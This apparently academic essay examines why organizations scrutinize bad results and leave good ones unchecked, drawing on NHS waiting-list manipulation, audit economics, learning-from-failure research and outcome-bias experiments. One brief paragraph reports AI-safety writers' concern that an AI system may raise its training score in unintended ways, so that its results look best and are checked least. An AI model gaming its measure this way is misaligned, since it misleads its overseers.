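# Why organizations scrutinize failures and wave through apparent successes

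## Background: how results decide what gets checked

Managers use figures on their organization's work to decide what to check. They tend to open an inquiry when a figure is bad, and to offer thanks or do nothing when it is good. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and accident investigators have written about this asymmetry, and they disagree about whether it is a fault.

The hospital aims to operate on at least 90 per cent of patients within 12 weeks of referral. Its hip clinic and eye clinic each treat 1,000 patients in the spring quarter. The hip clinic treats 79 per cent of its patients within 12 weeks, down from 88 per cent in the winter. The eye clinic treats 93 per cent in that time, up from 84 per cent. The board sends its only audit team to the hip clinic and congratulates the eye clinic.

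At the hip clinic, the auditors learn that a surgeon left in March, that the hospital has not replaced her, and that an operating theatre is empty two days a week. They also compare referral letters with operation dates and confirm the original figure that 790 of the 1,000 patients had their operation within 12 weeks. The audit was still worth doing, because the board now knows what to fix.

Suppose that in April the eye clinic changed how it records waiting. Until then the clock ran from referral to operation. Since April, booking staff have stopped the clock whenever a patient turns down a slot at a partner hospital forty miles away, and restarted it when a local slot comes up. They may not have meant to deceive anyone, since the rules let them pause the clock for patients who are unavailable, and a clerk can honestly read a refusal that way. Auditors who counted the full time from referral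 to operation would find that only 800 of the 1,000 patients had their operation within 12 weeks, down from 840 in the winter, and that another 130 counted as on time only because their clocks had stopped. Nobody learns that the clinic got worse while its reported figure improved, because the auditors are checking the hip clinic.

If the eye clinic had instead hired a second surgeon and actually treated 930 patients on time, the board would have seen the same 93 per cent.

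This example illustrates the terms used in the rest of the discussion. The *goal* is what the hospital wants, prompt treatment. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the recorded share of patients treated within 12 weeks. A *result* is one reading of the proxy, such as the eye clinic's 93 per cent for the spring, which managers then judge to be good or bad. The *proxy gap* is the difference between the proxy's value and how far the hospital has met the goal. It was 13 percentage points in the eye clinic and zero in the hip clinic. (Strictly, those numbers compare the proxy with a better proxy, calendar waits, which still leave out people whose doctors never referred them and how much pain anyone was in. In practice people can usually only estimate a proxy gap.) Each of the 130 late patients whom the eye clinic counted as on time is a *false pass*, a result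 that someone has recorded as a success although it does not meet the requirement.

*Scrutiny* means effort spent checking whether a result is what it appears to be. Most of the work in the hip clinic went into finding the cause of a result that everybody already accepted, which is not scrutiny in this sense. *Result-triggered oversight* increases after bad results and decreases after good ones, and the board practised it when it chose where to send its team. A *random audit* picks its target by chance. If the board had run one by tossing a coin, the auditors would have had an even chance of going to the eye clinic.

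### Waiting lists in Scotland and England

The eye clinic has real counterparts. In January 2008 the Scottish Government introduced a system for measuring hospital waits, known as New Ways, that excluded any period when a patient was unavailable for medical reasons, such as another illness, or social reasons, such as a holiday. In 2011 staff at NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, entered false periods of unavailability so that the board would appear to meet its targets. Audit Scotland, the national public spending watchdog, then checked whether other boards had done the same and published its findings in *Management of patients on NHS waiting lists* (2013).

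Across Scotland, the share of people waiting for inpatient treatment who were coded as unavailable for social reasons rose from 11 per cent in 2008 to just over 30 per cent in June 2011. In the quarter ending that June, boards reported that 3 per cent of inpatients had waited more than nine weeks, but the figure was 23 per cent by total elapsed time. The 20-point gap is an upper limit on false passes, not an estimate of them, because it includes real holidays, clock resets that the rules allowed, and patients who preferred to wait for their local hospital. Outside NHS Lothian, the auditors' sampling found only a few misused codes. The records had too little detail to distinguish between error, loose reading of the guidance, and manipulation.

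When waits began to lengthen in June 2011, the Scottish Government worked with five boards, including NHS Lothian, on the capacity of particular clinical areas. Officials paid much less attention to the growing use of unavailability codes, which was also in the published data. Audit Scotland concluded that the focus on targets had led to too little scrutiny of how boards were meeting them. In a single quarter, NHS Lothian's retrospective changes raised its count of unavailable patients by 1,417 inpatients and 2,708 outpatients, far more than at any other board. ISD Scotland, the statistics body that held this information, was not routinely monitoring such changes and had no role in challenging boards on their performance, and the Scottish Government did not have the information. Closer scrutiny came after journalists and members of the Scottish Parliament raised concerns.

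From late 2011 most boards used the codes less, and the percentage of patients waiting over 12 weeks started to rise. Audit Scotland called the reasons unclear, and demand was also growing, so the rise may not simply reflect waits that the codes had hidden. In a follow-up later in 2013, Audit Scotland reported that use of the codes was still falling and that the share of outpatients waiting over 12 weeks had risen from 3 to 5 per cent in a year.

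England had already had a similar problem. *Managers manipulated waiting lists to meet targets, auditors reveal* (Dobson, 2002) reported that government auditors had named hospital trusts that adjusted their lists inappropriately, and that the head of the NHS had promised spot checks on the figures. Years later, the National Audit Office still found that trusts differed in how they started, paused and stopped the clock on waiting times. It examined 650 orthopaedic cases in seven trusts. According to HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, 281 waits were correct and documented, 202 lacked the evidence to judge, and 167 contained at least one error. The net effect was to conceal delays, under-recording waits by an average of three weeks per patient. The BBC's *NHS waiting time data for elective surgery 'unreliable'* reported that the auditors could not tell whether any of this was deliberate.

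Good results do sometimes get questioned, though often by outsiders. England's waiting list has recently been falling, but the Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* reported that hospitals were completing only 86 treatment pathways for every 100 new referrals, which ought to make the list grow. Part of the explanation is what HSJ calls unreported removals, names that leave the list without appearing in the published count of treatments. NHS England replied that validation, its regular review of who still needs to be on the list, has only a small effect, and credited the fall to more treatment. Removing people who no longer need an operation is proper, but it is a different achievement from treating them.

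These cases show that people did little checking while the reported results looked acceptable, but not that good results caused anyone to check less than before.

### Management by exception

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, recommended an early form of result-triggered oversight in *Shop Management* (1911). He described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", all of which the manager felt he should initial. Taylor proposed that the manager instead receive only short comparative reports, in which an assistant had already marked every exception to past averages or to the standard. The manager could then take in the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on larger questions. Managers now call this *management by exception*. They look only at departures from plan and leave the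 rest to their staff.

Taylor wanted the assistant to mark "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". A manager who followed him would have noticed the eye clinic, since its nine-point jump in a quarter was as unusual as the hip clinic's nine-point fall. At least some later versions of the principle leave out the good exceptions. Oliver Wight's *Management by Exception*, a consultancy glossary entry, applies the principle to budgets, where small variances call for no action and unacceptably large *adverse* variances do. It doesn't mention large favourable ones.

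How much a manager sees therefore depends on what counts as an exception, which writers on management long said little about. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that nobody could manage by exception without a definition, and defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. This definition covers improvements as well as failures. It would also have helped in the hospital, because somebody would have had to name the cause of the eye clinic's rise, and "we hired a surgeon" is easy to confirm.

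Even the two-sided rule can miss gradual gains. If the eye clinic had altered its recording little by little and gained one point a quarter, no single quarter would have looked exceptional, and the past average that Taylor's assistant used for comparison would have risen along with the figure.

### Aspiration levels and the search for problems

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described what firms do, rejecting the assumption that firms maximize profit with full knowledge of their options. In their account, a firm has an *aspiration level*, the lowest performance it regards as satisfactory. When performance falls below that level, the firm looks for a remedy, a process they called *problemistic search*. People look close to the symptom and close to what they already do, and they stop at the first remedy that seems good enough. When performance is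 above the aspiration level, managers tend to keep the status quo.

The aspiration level itself moves. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, give the original formula in this form:

A(t) = a₁ · A(t−1) + a₂ · P(t−1) + a₃ · C(t−1), with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Here A is the aspiration level, P is the firm's own performance, C is the performance of comparable firms, and t is the period. The new aspiration is a weighted average of the old one, the firm's last result and its peers' last result.

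Suppose the new aspiration gives a weight of 0.5 to the previous aspiration, 0.3 to the clinic's latest result and 0.2 to the average at comparable clinics. Suppose also that the eye clinic's managers had been content with 86 per cent, and that comparable clinics average 85. The winter result of 84 was below aspiration, so the managers looked for a remedy at the booking desk, which was close to the symptom. There they found a new way of counting that raised the figure to 93, and they stopped searching. The new aspiration is 0.5 × 86 + 0.3 × 93 + 0.2 × 85, or 87.9. Had the managers seen the true figure of 80 per cent, the aspiration would have fallen to 84.0 and they would have kept searching.

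The false gain raises the clinic's own aspiration by 3.9 points. If the staff went back to counting honestly and the clinic still scored 80, it would be almost eight points short, which gives them a strong reason not to go back. A hip clinic that compares itself with the eye clinic would also have an aspiration 2.6 points too high, and would look that much worse by comparison.

The formula is only a rough guide to how people behave. Sinha and colleagues tested it on teams of MBA students who ran a simulated battery maker for up to eight simulated years and set their own sales goals. The best-fitting of the four models they compared separates a firm's comparison with its own past from its comparison with its peers, and lets results above the aspiration level count differently from results below it. The test used students in a game and concerned how goals change, so it bears only indirectly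 on who gets checked. Studies of real firms have complicated the theory's account of when firms search. Firms close to bankruptcy often search less, and firms doing well sometimes use spare money to experiment.

This theory also does not fully fit the hospital problem, because problemistic search is a search for better performance, which is different from scrutiny. A manager can search hard without asking whether the number is true, as the eye clinic's managers did. Cyert and March explain why attention goes to disappointing results, but on their account nothing prompts anyone to ask whether a satisfactory result is sound.

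### The claims in dispute

Put together, the worry about result-triggered oversight is a chain of four claims:

1. People judge by outcomes.
2. Good outcomes lead organizations to monitor less.
3. Where there is less monitoring, practice and proxies depart from the goal.
4. The good numbers then hide the departure.

If all four claims hold, they form a loop, because the numbers that hide the departure from good practice are also the outcomes by which people judge. But some of the claims can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence. An organization whose members all judge by outcomes may still monitor steadily because a law or contract fixes the inspection schedule. Staff whom nobody watches may keep to good practice out of habit or professional pride. And people may notice a departure regardless of the proxy, when patients complain or a machine breaks.

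Economists who defend scrutinizing failures more than successes argue that checking is costly and that a bad result is usually better evidence of trouble than a good one. On this view, a board with only one audit team should send it to the hip clinic with bad results.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider could have known. Psychologists who study it argue that it is an error, because it leads people to approve of a gamble that paid off when they would have condemned the same gamble had it failed.

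Sociologists and accident investigators look at longer periods, often years. They argue that repeated success loosens safety practice, partly through what Scott Snook called practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

Some writers on AI safety extend the worry to AI systems, which developers train and select by measurable scores. They argue that if a system raises its score in a way its developers did not want, its results will look best, and people will check them least, where the score no longer reflects the developers' goal.

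## The case for checking failures first

Suppose the hospital board has one audit team and a hundred clinics instead of two. Ten clinics have a real problem, such as a missing surgeon, and eight of them report a bad figure. Nine of the ninety sound clinics also report a bad figure because they had a bad quarter by chance. The board then sees 17 bad figures, 8 of them from clinics with a problem, and 83 good figures, 2 of them from clinics with a problem. The audit team has a 47 per cent chance of finding a problem at a clinic with a bad figure and a 2.4 per cent chance at a clinic with a good one. It would have to visit about forty clinics with good figures to expect to find one problem.

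Before seeing any figures, the board would put the chance of trouble at 10 per cent for each clinic. A bad figure raises that estimate by 37 percentage points, while a good one lowers it by less than 8. When most results are good, a good result is roughly what the board expected, so it can't change the estimate much.

This calculation depends heavily on eight of the ten troubled clinics reporting bad figures. If staff at the troubled clinics could improve their figures by changing how they record waits, so that only one of the ten reported a bad figure, the board would see ten bad figures, one of them from a troubled clinic, and ninety good figures, nine of them from troubled clinics. The chance of trouble would be 10 per cent in both groups, so the figures would not help the board choose where to look. The case for checking bad figures first therefore depends on who produces the figures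 and what they stand to gain. Economists have studied this problem most fully for loans.

### Checking a borrower's word

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why so many contracts are simple. A closely held firm, for example, usually borrows by promising a fixed sum, although investors could in principle take a share of its earnings. He argued that only the borrower knows what the project earned and that finding out costs money, a problem economists call *costly state verification*.

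Suppose a project returns 100 four times in five and 40 otherwise, an audit costs 5, and the borrower promises to repay 60. If the lender never audited, a borrower who had made 100 would claim to have made 40, hand that over, and keep 60 instead of 40. So the lender audits every claim of 40. An honest borrower loses the whole 40, of which 5 pays for the audit, and a lying one loses all 100.

The lender doesn't need to audit a claim of 100, because a borrower with only 40 who claimed 100 would owe 60 and could not pay it. Auditing every loan would cost 5 per loan, while auditing only the low claims costs 1 per loan on average.

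Townsend proved a general version of this. Write y for the return, g(y) for the payment to the lender, and S for the set of returns that lead to an audit. Borrowers will stick to the contract only if

- g(y) equals some constant C for every y outside S, and
- g(y) plus the cost of the audit is less than C for every y inside S.

He then showed that in the best contract of this kind, S contains all the returns below some cut-off and none above it. In the example, C is 60 and the cut-off lies between 40 and 100. A borrower who made 100 and one who made 500 both owe 60, so neither gains by reporting the other amount, and the lender can leave good reports unchecked.

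Townsend assumed that an audit reveals the return without error and, at first, that the lender either always audits a given report or never does. He then showed that this all-or-nothing rule is wasteful. In the example, a borrower with 100 who claims 40 keeps 60 if nobody checks and nothing if somebody does, while an honest borrower keeps 40. If the borrower cares only about his average takings, auditing one in three claims of 40 is enough to remove any gain from lying, since two thirds of 60 is 40. That cuts the average cost of auditing from 1 to 0.33. The lender still chooses at random only among the bad reports, not among all results. Townsend conjectured that the chance of an audit should never rise with the reported return, and that it should perhaps be zero for high returns.

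The incentive reverses when a manager is paid for reporting a high value. A mining company employs a manager to report whether a new mine is worth 100 or 40. The value stays in the ground, so no payment confirms the report. The company pays a bonus of 20 for a report of 100 and nothing for a report of 40. A manager whose mine is worth 40 gains 20 by claiming 100, while a manager whose mine is worth 100 would lose the bonus by claiming 40. The company can therefore believe every low report but has to check the high ones.

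Auditing high reports will also cost the company more than auditing cost the lender. If four mines in five really are worth 100, auditing every high report costs at least 4 per mine. The company can also save money by auditing at random. If it audits one high report in ten, a fine of more than 180 makes lying unprofitable on average. If the law limits the fine to 20, the company has to audit more than half of the high reports.

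The eye clinic's staff were in the same position as the mine manager. They had a target to meet, none of them stood to gain by overstating patients' waits, and they lost nothing by reporting good results. By Townsend's reasoning, the auditors should have gone to the eye clinic if their job was to find out whether the figures were true.

### Which results to investigate

In the 1980s, accounting researchers studied a related problem, in which an employer sees an employee's results but not the effort behind them, and can pay to investigate what the employee did. Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, treated this as a choice of *investigation region*, the set of results that trigger an investigation. A *lower-tailed* policy investigates only the worst results, an *upper-tailed* policy only the best, and a *two-tailed* policy both. Taylor's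 rule about marking exceptions at either end was two-tailed.

Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, found that in a variety of settings the best policy is lower-tailed, meaning that the employer investigates if and only if output falls below some critical level. Random investigation does no better. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* extended this to employers who can choose how much to spend on each investigation. If extra spending brings diminishing returns, the best amount to spend falls as the result improves.

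One reason for results like these is that rewards and penalties cost less when an employee's pay is low. Suppose an employee's satisfaction depends on percentage changes in pay. To motivate her, the employer raises her pay by a tenth if an investigation finds that she worked hard, and divides it by 1.1 if it does not. After a bad result, when her pay is 20, she gets either 22 or 18.18. These average 20.09, so the gamble costs the employer 0.09. After a good result, when her pay is 100, she gets either 110 or 90.91, and the gamble costs 0.45. Investigating failures therefore provides the same motivation at a fifth of the cost.

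But this depends on the employee's attitude to money. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of her pay, the gamble costs the same at either level and the advantage of investigating failures disappears. If she is less averse to risk than that, it can be cheaper to investigate successes. Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, replied to Baiman and Demski by arguing for two-tailed investigation. Economists seem to have good grounds for expecting lower-tailed policies in many cases, but no general theorem that failures should always be investigated first.

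A more basic limit is that Dye assumes the employer already knows the output and is paying to learn about the work that produced it. The proxy gap is therefore zero, and a false pass cannot occur. His result supports the board's visit to the hip clinic, where the question was what had gone wrong, but it has no bearing on whether the eye clinic treated 93 per cent of its patients on time.

### Inspecting firms according to their records

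Regulators also use past results to decide whom to inspect, and the best-known defence of this practice began with a puzzle about pollution law. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty for a violation is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply a significant part of the time. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model, in which the regulator keeps two groups of firms with different inspection rates and fines, and moves firms between them according to what inspectors have found.

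Suppose that complying costs a firm 3 per quarter and that the law caps fines at 10. If inspectors visit one firm in seven each quarter, the expected fine is 1.43, and every firm breaks the rule. Now suppose the regulator divides the firms:

- In the lenient group, inspectors visit one firm in ten each quarter. They don't fine a violator, but they move it to the strict group.
- In the strict group, inspectors visit one firm in four. They fine violators 10 and send compliant firms back to the lenient group.

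The expected fine in the strict group is 2.5, still less than the cost of complying. But a firm there does best to comply, because passing an inspection is its only way back to the lenient group. On average, it spends four quarters in the strict group, complying, and then ten in the lenient group, breaking the rule. Inspectors still visit one firm in seven overall, but firms now comply 29 per cent of the time. Economists call this extra compliance *enforcement leverage*.

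In this example, the threat of the strict group does not keep firms with clean records honest. Every firm in the lenient group breaks the rule, and the leverage works only on firms in the strict group, which want to get out. The threat would keep a lenient-group firm honest only if life in the strict group were much worse than just having to comply, for instance because inspections disrupt production or customers hear about them. With these numbers, the extra burden would have to exceed 7.5 per quarter, so a regulator that relies on the threat needs to know that the burden is that large.

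Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a scheme that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and lets them out only when an inspection shows that they comply. In the example, inspectors would never visit the lenient group. Each quarter the regulator would move one in ten lenient firms, chosen by lot, into the strict group, and would get the same 29 per cent compliance with half the inspections. So in this setting the regulator can decide whom to watch closely without a bad result, but it needs a good result, confirmed by an inspector, to decide whom to stop watching.

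Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's conclusion also depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and showed that it need not hold without those assumptions. Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan explained with a simple model in which people make mistakes in choosing what is best for them.

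The model's most important assumption here is that inspectors see correctly whether a firm complies, and that a firm's record consists of their findings rather than its own reports. The model can justify visiting a firm less often after an inspector has confirmed that it complies, but it doesn't justify leaving the eye clinic alone because of a figure that the clinic's own staff produced.

### What launches and operations teach

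Another argument for studying failures is that organizations learn more from them. The standard evidence is *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of organizations worldwide that launched vehicles into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Madsen and Desai counted each organization's earlier successes and failures separately and related each count to the chance that its next launch would fail. They found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

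If organizations learn more from failures, part of the reason may be that they investigate them more thoroughly. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a special commission sifted through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Flights that land safely don't get that scrutiny. Failures may also contain more information, and a comparison of launch records cannot easily separate the two explanations.

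The evidence on surgeons fits the claim less well. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009 as they took up a new bypass operation, performed without stopping the patient's heart. The researchers analysed 6,516 usable operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. They adjusted for each patient's age, illnesses and other risks, for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for the date.

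They found the following, holding the other counts fixed:

| Each additional earlier operation | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| A death among the surgeon's own patients | up about 19 per cent |
| A success among the surgeon's own patients | down about 0.7 per cent |
| A death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital | down about 3.5 per cent |
| A success among colleagues' patients | no clear change |

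Surgeons improved after their own successes and their colleagues' failures, but got worse after their own failures. The researchers' explanation was that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's failures on something those people did, which can then be avoided. A surgeon's own failures did less harm to later performance when the surgeon had more past successes, or when colleagues had also had more failures.

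The estimate for colleagues' deaths is shaky, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. If it is right, it still supports examining failures, but it suggests that someone other than the person who failed should do it.

Both studies rely on a statistical method that has since been seriously criticized. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder generated artificial records of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so that no learning could occur. They then applied this method, which predicts each outcome from separate running totals of past successes and failures. For most of the records, the method produced a statistically significant effect, usually one that looked like learning from failure.

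The problem is partly mechanical. If a company's rockets fail at random and its launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures, every group but the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the launch after a failure starts a new group. The failure in each of these groups therefore comes when the company has the most successes behind it. This makes past successes appear to cause failure, and the estimated effect of past failures shifts in the opposite direction to offset this, so they appear protective. The running totals also drift upwards in a way that ordinary significance tests don't allow for, so chance patterns appear significant too often.

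Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants. When they assigned deaths to patients at random, the common method showed a benefit from past deaths about twice as large as in the real records. They also tested more simply, on about 111,600 transplants, whether a death within a day of one operation changed the next patient's chances at the same centre. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of a little over 1 per cent. The estimate is noisy, but it gives no sign that centres learned from the death. The journal that published the paper gave it a prize this year, and the prize committee wrote in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) that the flaw shaped the conclusions of an entire literature.

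Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the rocket or surgeon studies, and they said their results do not necessarily refute earlier work. But the flaw tends to produce the pattern Madsen and Desai found. It works against finding that surgeons learn from their own successes, an exception Bennett and Snyder noted. That finding is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact, although the tests may still overstate its statistical significance.

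Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, describe the research as showing that organizations learn from failure when failures are rare and their causes fairly clear, but as leaving it unclear what happens in other conditions. Given Bennett and Snyder's work, even the first finding needs better tests. I therefore think the arithmetic about where problems are likely to be is a stronger reason to check failures first than the claim that organizations learn more from failure than from success.

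### When the defence holds

These arguments all work best when someone other than the person being judged measures the result. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal", which makes a launch record about as trustworthy as records get. The lender's cash and Harrington's inspectors are also independent checks, but clinic staff who decide when the clock stops are measuring their own results.

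The case for checking failures first is also weaker if people gain by making results look better than they were. Checking failures first can itself create this incentive, because if a bad figure brings in the auditors, people have a reason to report a good one even without a bonus or target. Blame adds to the incentive. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations handle mistakes. Executives told her that perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that people treated 70 to 90 per cent as if they did. As a result, she wrote, many failures go unreported. If an organization responds to failure this way, concealed bad results will gradually accumulate among its good ones, and the 2.4 per cent chance of finding trouble there will rise.

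Finally, even an accurate measure that nobody has tampered with has to be close to the goal. Reaching orbit is most of what a launch company wants, but surviving until discharge is only part of what a heart patient wants. A surgeon can also raise the survival rate by turning away the sickest patients, even if an independent clerk records every death correctly, which is why KC and colleagues had to adjust for how ill the patients were.

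The hospital board could meet the first condition by having its own staff calculate waits from referral letters and operation dates. It could then justify sending its only audit team to the hip clinic, at least for waiting times. But the staff would first have to go through the eye clinic's records as well.

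## The case that good outcomes distort judgement

The economic case for checking failures before successes assumes that managers give a result only the weight it deserves as evidence. Psychologists who study outcome bias have found in experiments that people often give it more.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, pointed out that a decider often knows things that the judge does not, which they called *actor information*. A patient's death may suggest that the surgeon knew of a danger and ignored it, so a judge who can't see what the surgeon knew can reasonably think worse of her. But if the judge already knows everything she knew, the judge learns nothing more about her decision from the death. Baron and Hershey therefore looked for outcome bias in cases where they had given the judge all of the decider's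 information.

### One operation with two endings

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain has had to give up work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. Another case on the list is identical except that the man dies.

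The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking that went into it. For the decisions to operate, the average ratings were:

| Operation | Who decided | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
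| Heart | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, successes scored 0.70 points higher on average. One pair, about a physician who ordered a worthless test, showed no real difference. The students rated the success higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failure higher in 9 per cent. In the rest they gave both the same rating, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

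Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but they had also rated successes higher.

The bias may arise because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In a second experiment, 41 students also rated the importance of each argument for and against the decision. After a good outcome they gave relatively more weight to the arguments in favour, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. The bias also appeared in the other cases, so attention can't fully explain it.

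### Ruling out hidden knowledge

The students may not have believed that they knew everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey ran three more experiments that made this less plausible.

In the third experiment, 40 students judged choices about money on a scale from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel settled the gamble, so nobody could know beforehand how it would end. The students gave the decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave his choice an average of 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if he learned that it would have paid $300.

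The fourth experiment dealt with surgical skill, which some people in a pilot study had given as a reason to count the outcome. Baron and Hershey told 29 participants that the physician only made the decision, and that hospital staff performed the operation, with the physician having no control over who operated. They then discarded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. One participant who defended counting the outcome wrote that a good one "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". The remaining participants still rated decisions with good outcomes 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale. They also expected physicians whose patients did well to be more competent in future, by 3.4 points out of 100. These effects are small, and in 62 per cent of pairs they predicted the same competence either way.

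In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class Baron taught each read only one version of a story, so they could not compare two endings. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. The other student drew once from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. If every mix is equally likely at the start, one red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of another to about two thirds, so a student who has just won should stay with that deck, while one who has just lost should switch. The student who won both times therefore made a worse decision by switching than the student who lost both times.

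The class judged the other way. Of the 29 who read that the student had won, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Most of the others did not change their minds.

Baron and Hershey conceded that some people may not believe what an experimenter tells them about the decider's knowledge, but argued that these people's judgement is still biased if they have no good reason for the disbelief. People have little reason for such disbelief in the roulette wheel case.

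Organizations seldom face gambles with known odds, and in most of them the person making a decision knows more than the person judging it. Suppose nine in ten of a hospital's decisions to operate are sound, and that patients die after 8 per cent of sound decisions and 24 per cent of poor ones. A reviewer who knows only that a patient died should raise the chance that the decision was poor from 10 to 25 per cent. If the patient lived, the reviewer should lower it to about 8 per cent. But if the reviewer reads the file and finds that the decision was sound, the death should not change the verdict. The outcome is a good reason to open one file before another, as the economists say, but it should carry little weight once the reviewer knows what the surgeon knew.

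Hershey and Baron later raised this objection against other researchers. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), they criticized studies of judgement by outcomes for not establishing that it is a bias. Raanan Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". He added that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. Both sides have a point in the hospital's case, where a death makes it more likely that the decision was poor, but three in four deaths still follow sound decisions.

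### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. They used only the heart operation. Each participant read one of four versions, which differed in whether the patient or the physician decided and whether the operation succeeded or failed.

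Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed, on the original scale from −3 to 3. Psychologists often measure such a gap with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, and by convention a value of about 0.8 or more is large. Here *d* was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988.

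The method may partly explain the increase. Participants in 2023 never saw the same case twice, so they couldn't remember and repeat an earlier answer. But Aiyer and colleagues also asked each participant, as an attention check shortly before the rating, whether the operation had succeeded. They acknowledged that this question could have made the outcome more prominent or hinted that it was supposed to matter.

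The new study also weakens a striking claim from 1988, that people who judge by outcomes break their own rule against doing so. Most participants in 2023 did not hold that rule. Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answers in the four groups ranged from 4.1 to 4.5. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2. They still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 versus 0.96), but with so few people the size of their bias is very uncertain. Since participants answered this question after rating the decision, some may have been justifying the rating they had just given.

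Aiyer and colleagues added further questions to the experiment. Participants who read about a success held the decider more responsible for the decision (6.0 on a seven-point scale, against 5.5 after a failure) and were more inclined to think that most people would have decided the same way (4.0 out of 5, against 3.8). An exploratory analysis suggested that this belief about other people accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the outcome bias. The researchers found no such evidence that responsibility, or people's views on whether outcomes should count, helped explain the bias.

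Neither study asked anyone to rate the decision without knowing the outcome, so their results don't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. If failure lowers ratings, the main danger is that managers will blame people for bad luck, but if success raises them, managers will also approve of bad decisions that happened to work.

### Near misses

A manager who approves of bad decisions that worked is likely to go on making them, or to let others do so. The clearest examples are near misses, in which a disaster could easily have happened but luck prevented it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants, including those from NASA, rated the manager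 of the near miss much like the manager of the success, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

Dillon and Tinsley then studied how near misses affect later choices. They had students run a simulated mission, choosing each day's operations and earning payoffs. In one experiment, two groups read the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses, and that group went on to make riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguished the statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the *felt* risk, and explained that the near misses had made the students feel safer. In related experiments about hurricanes, people who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

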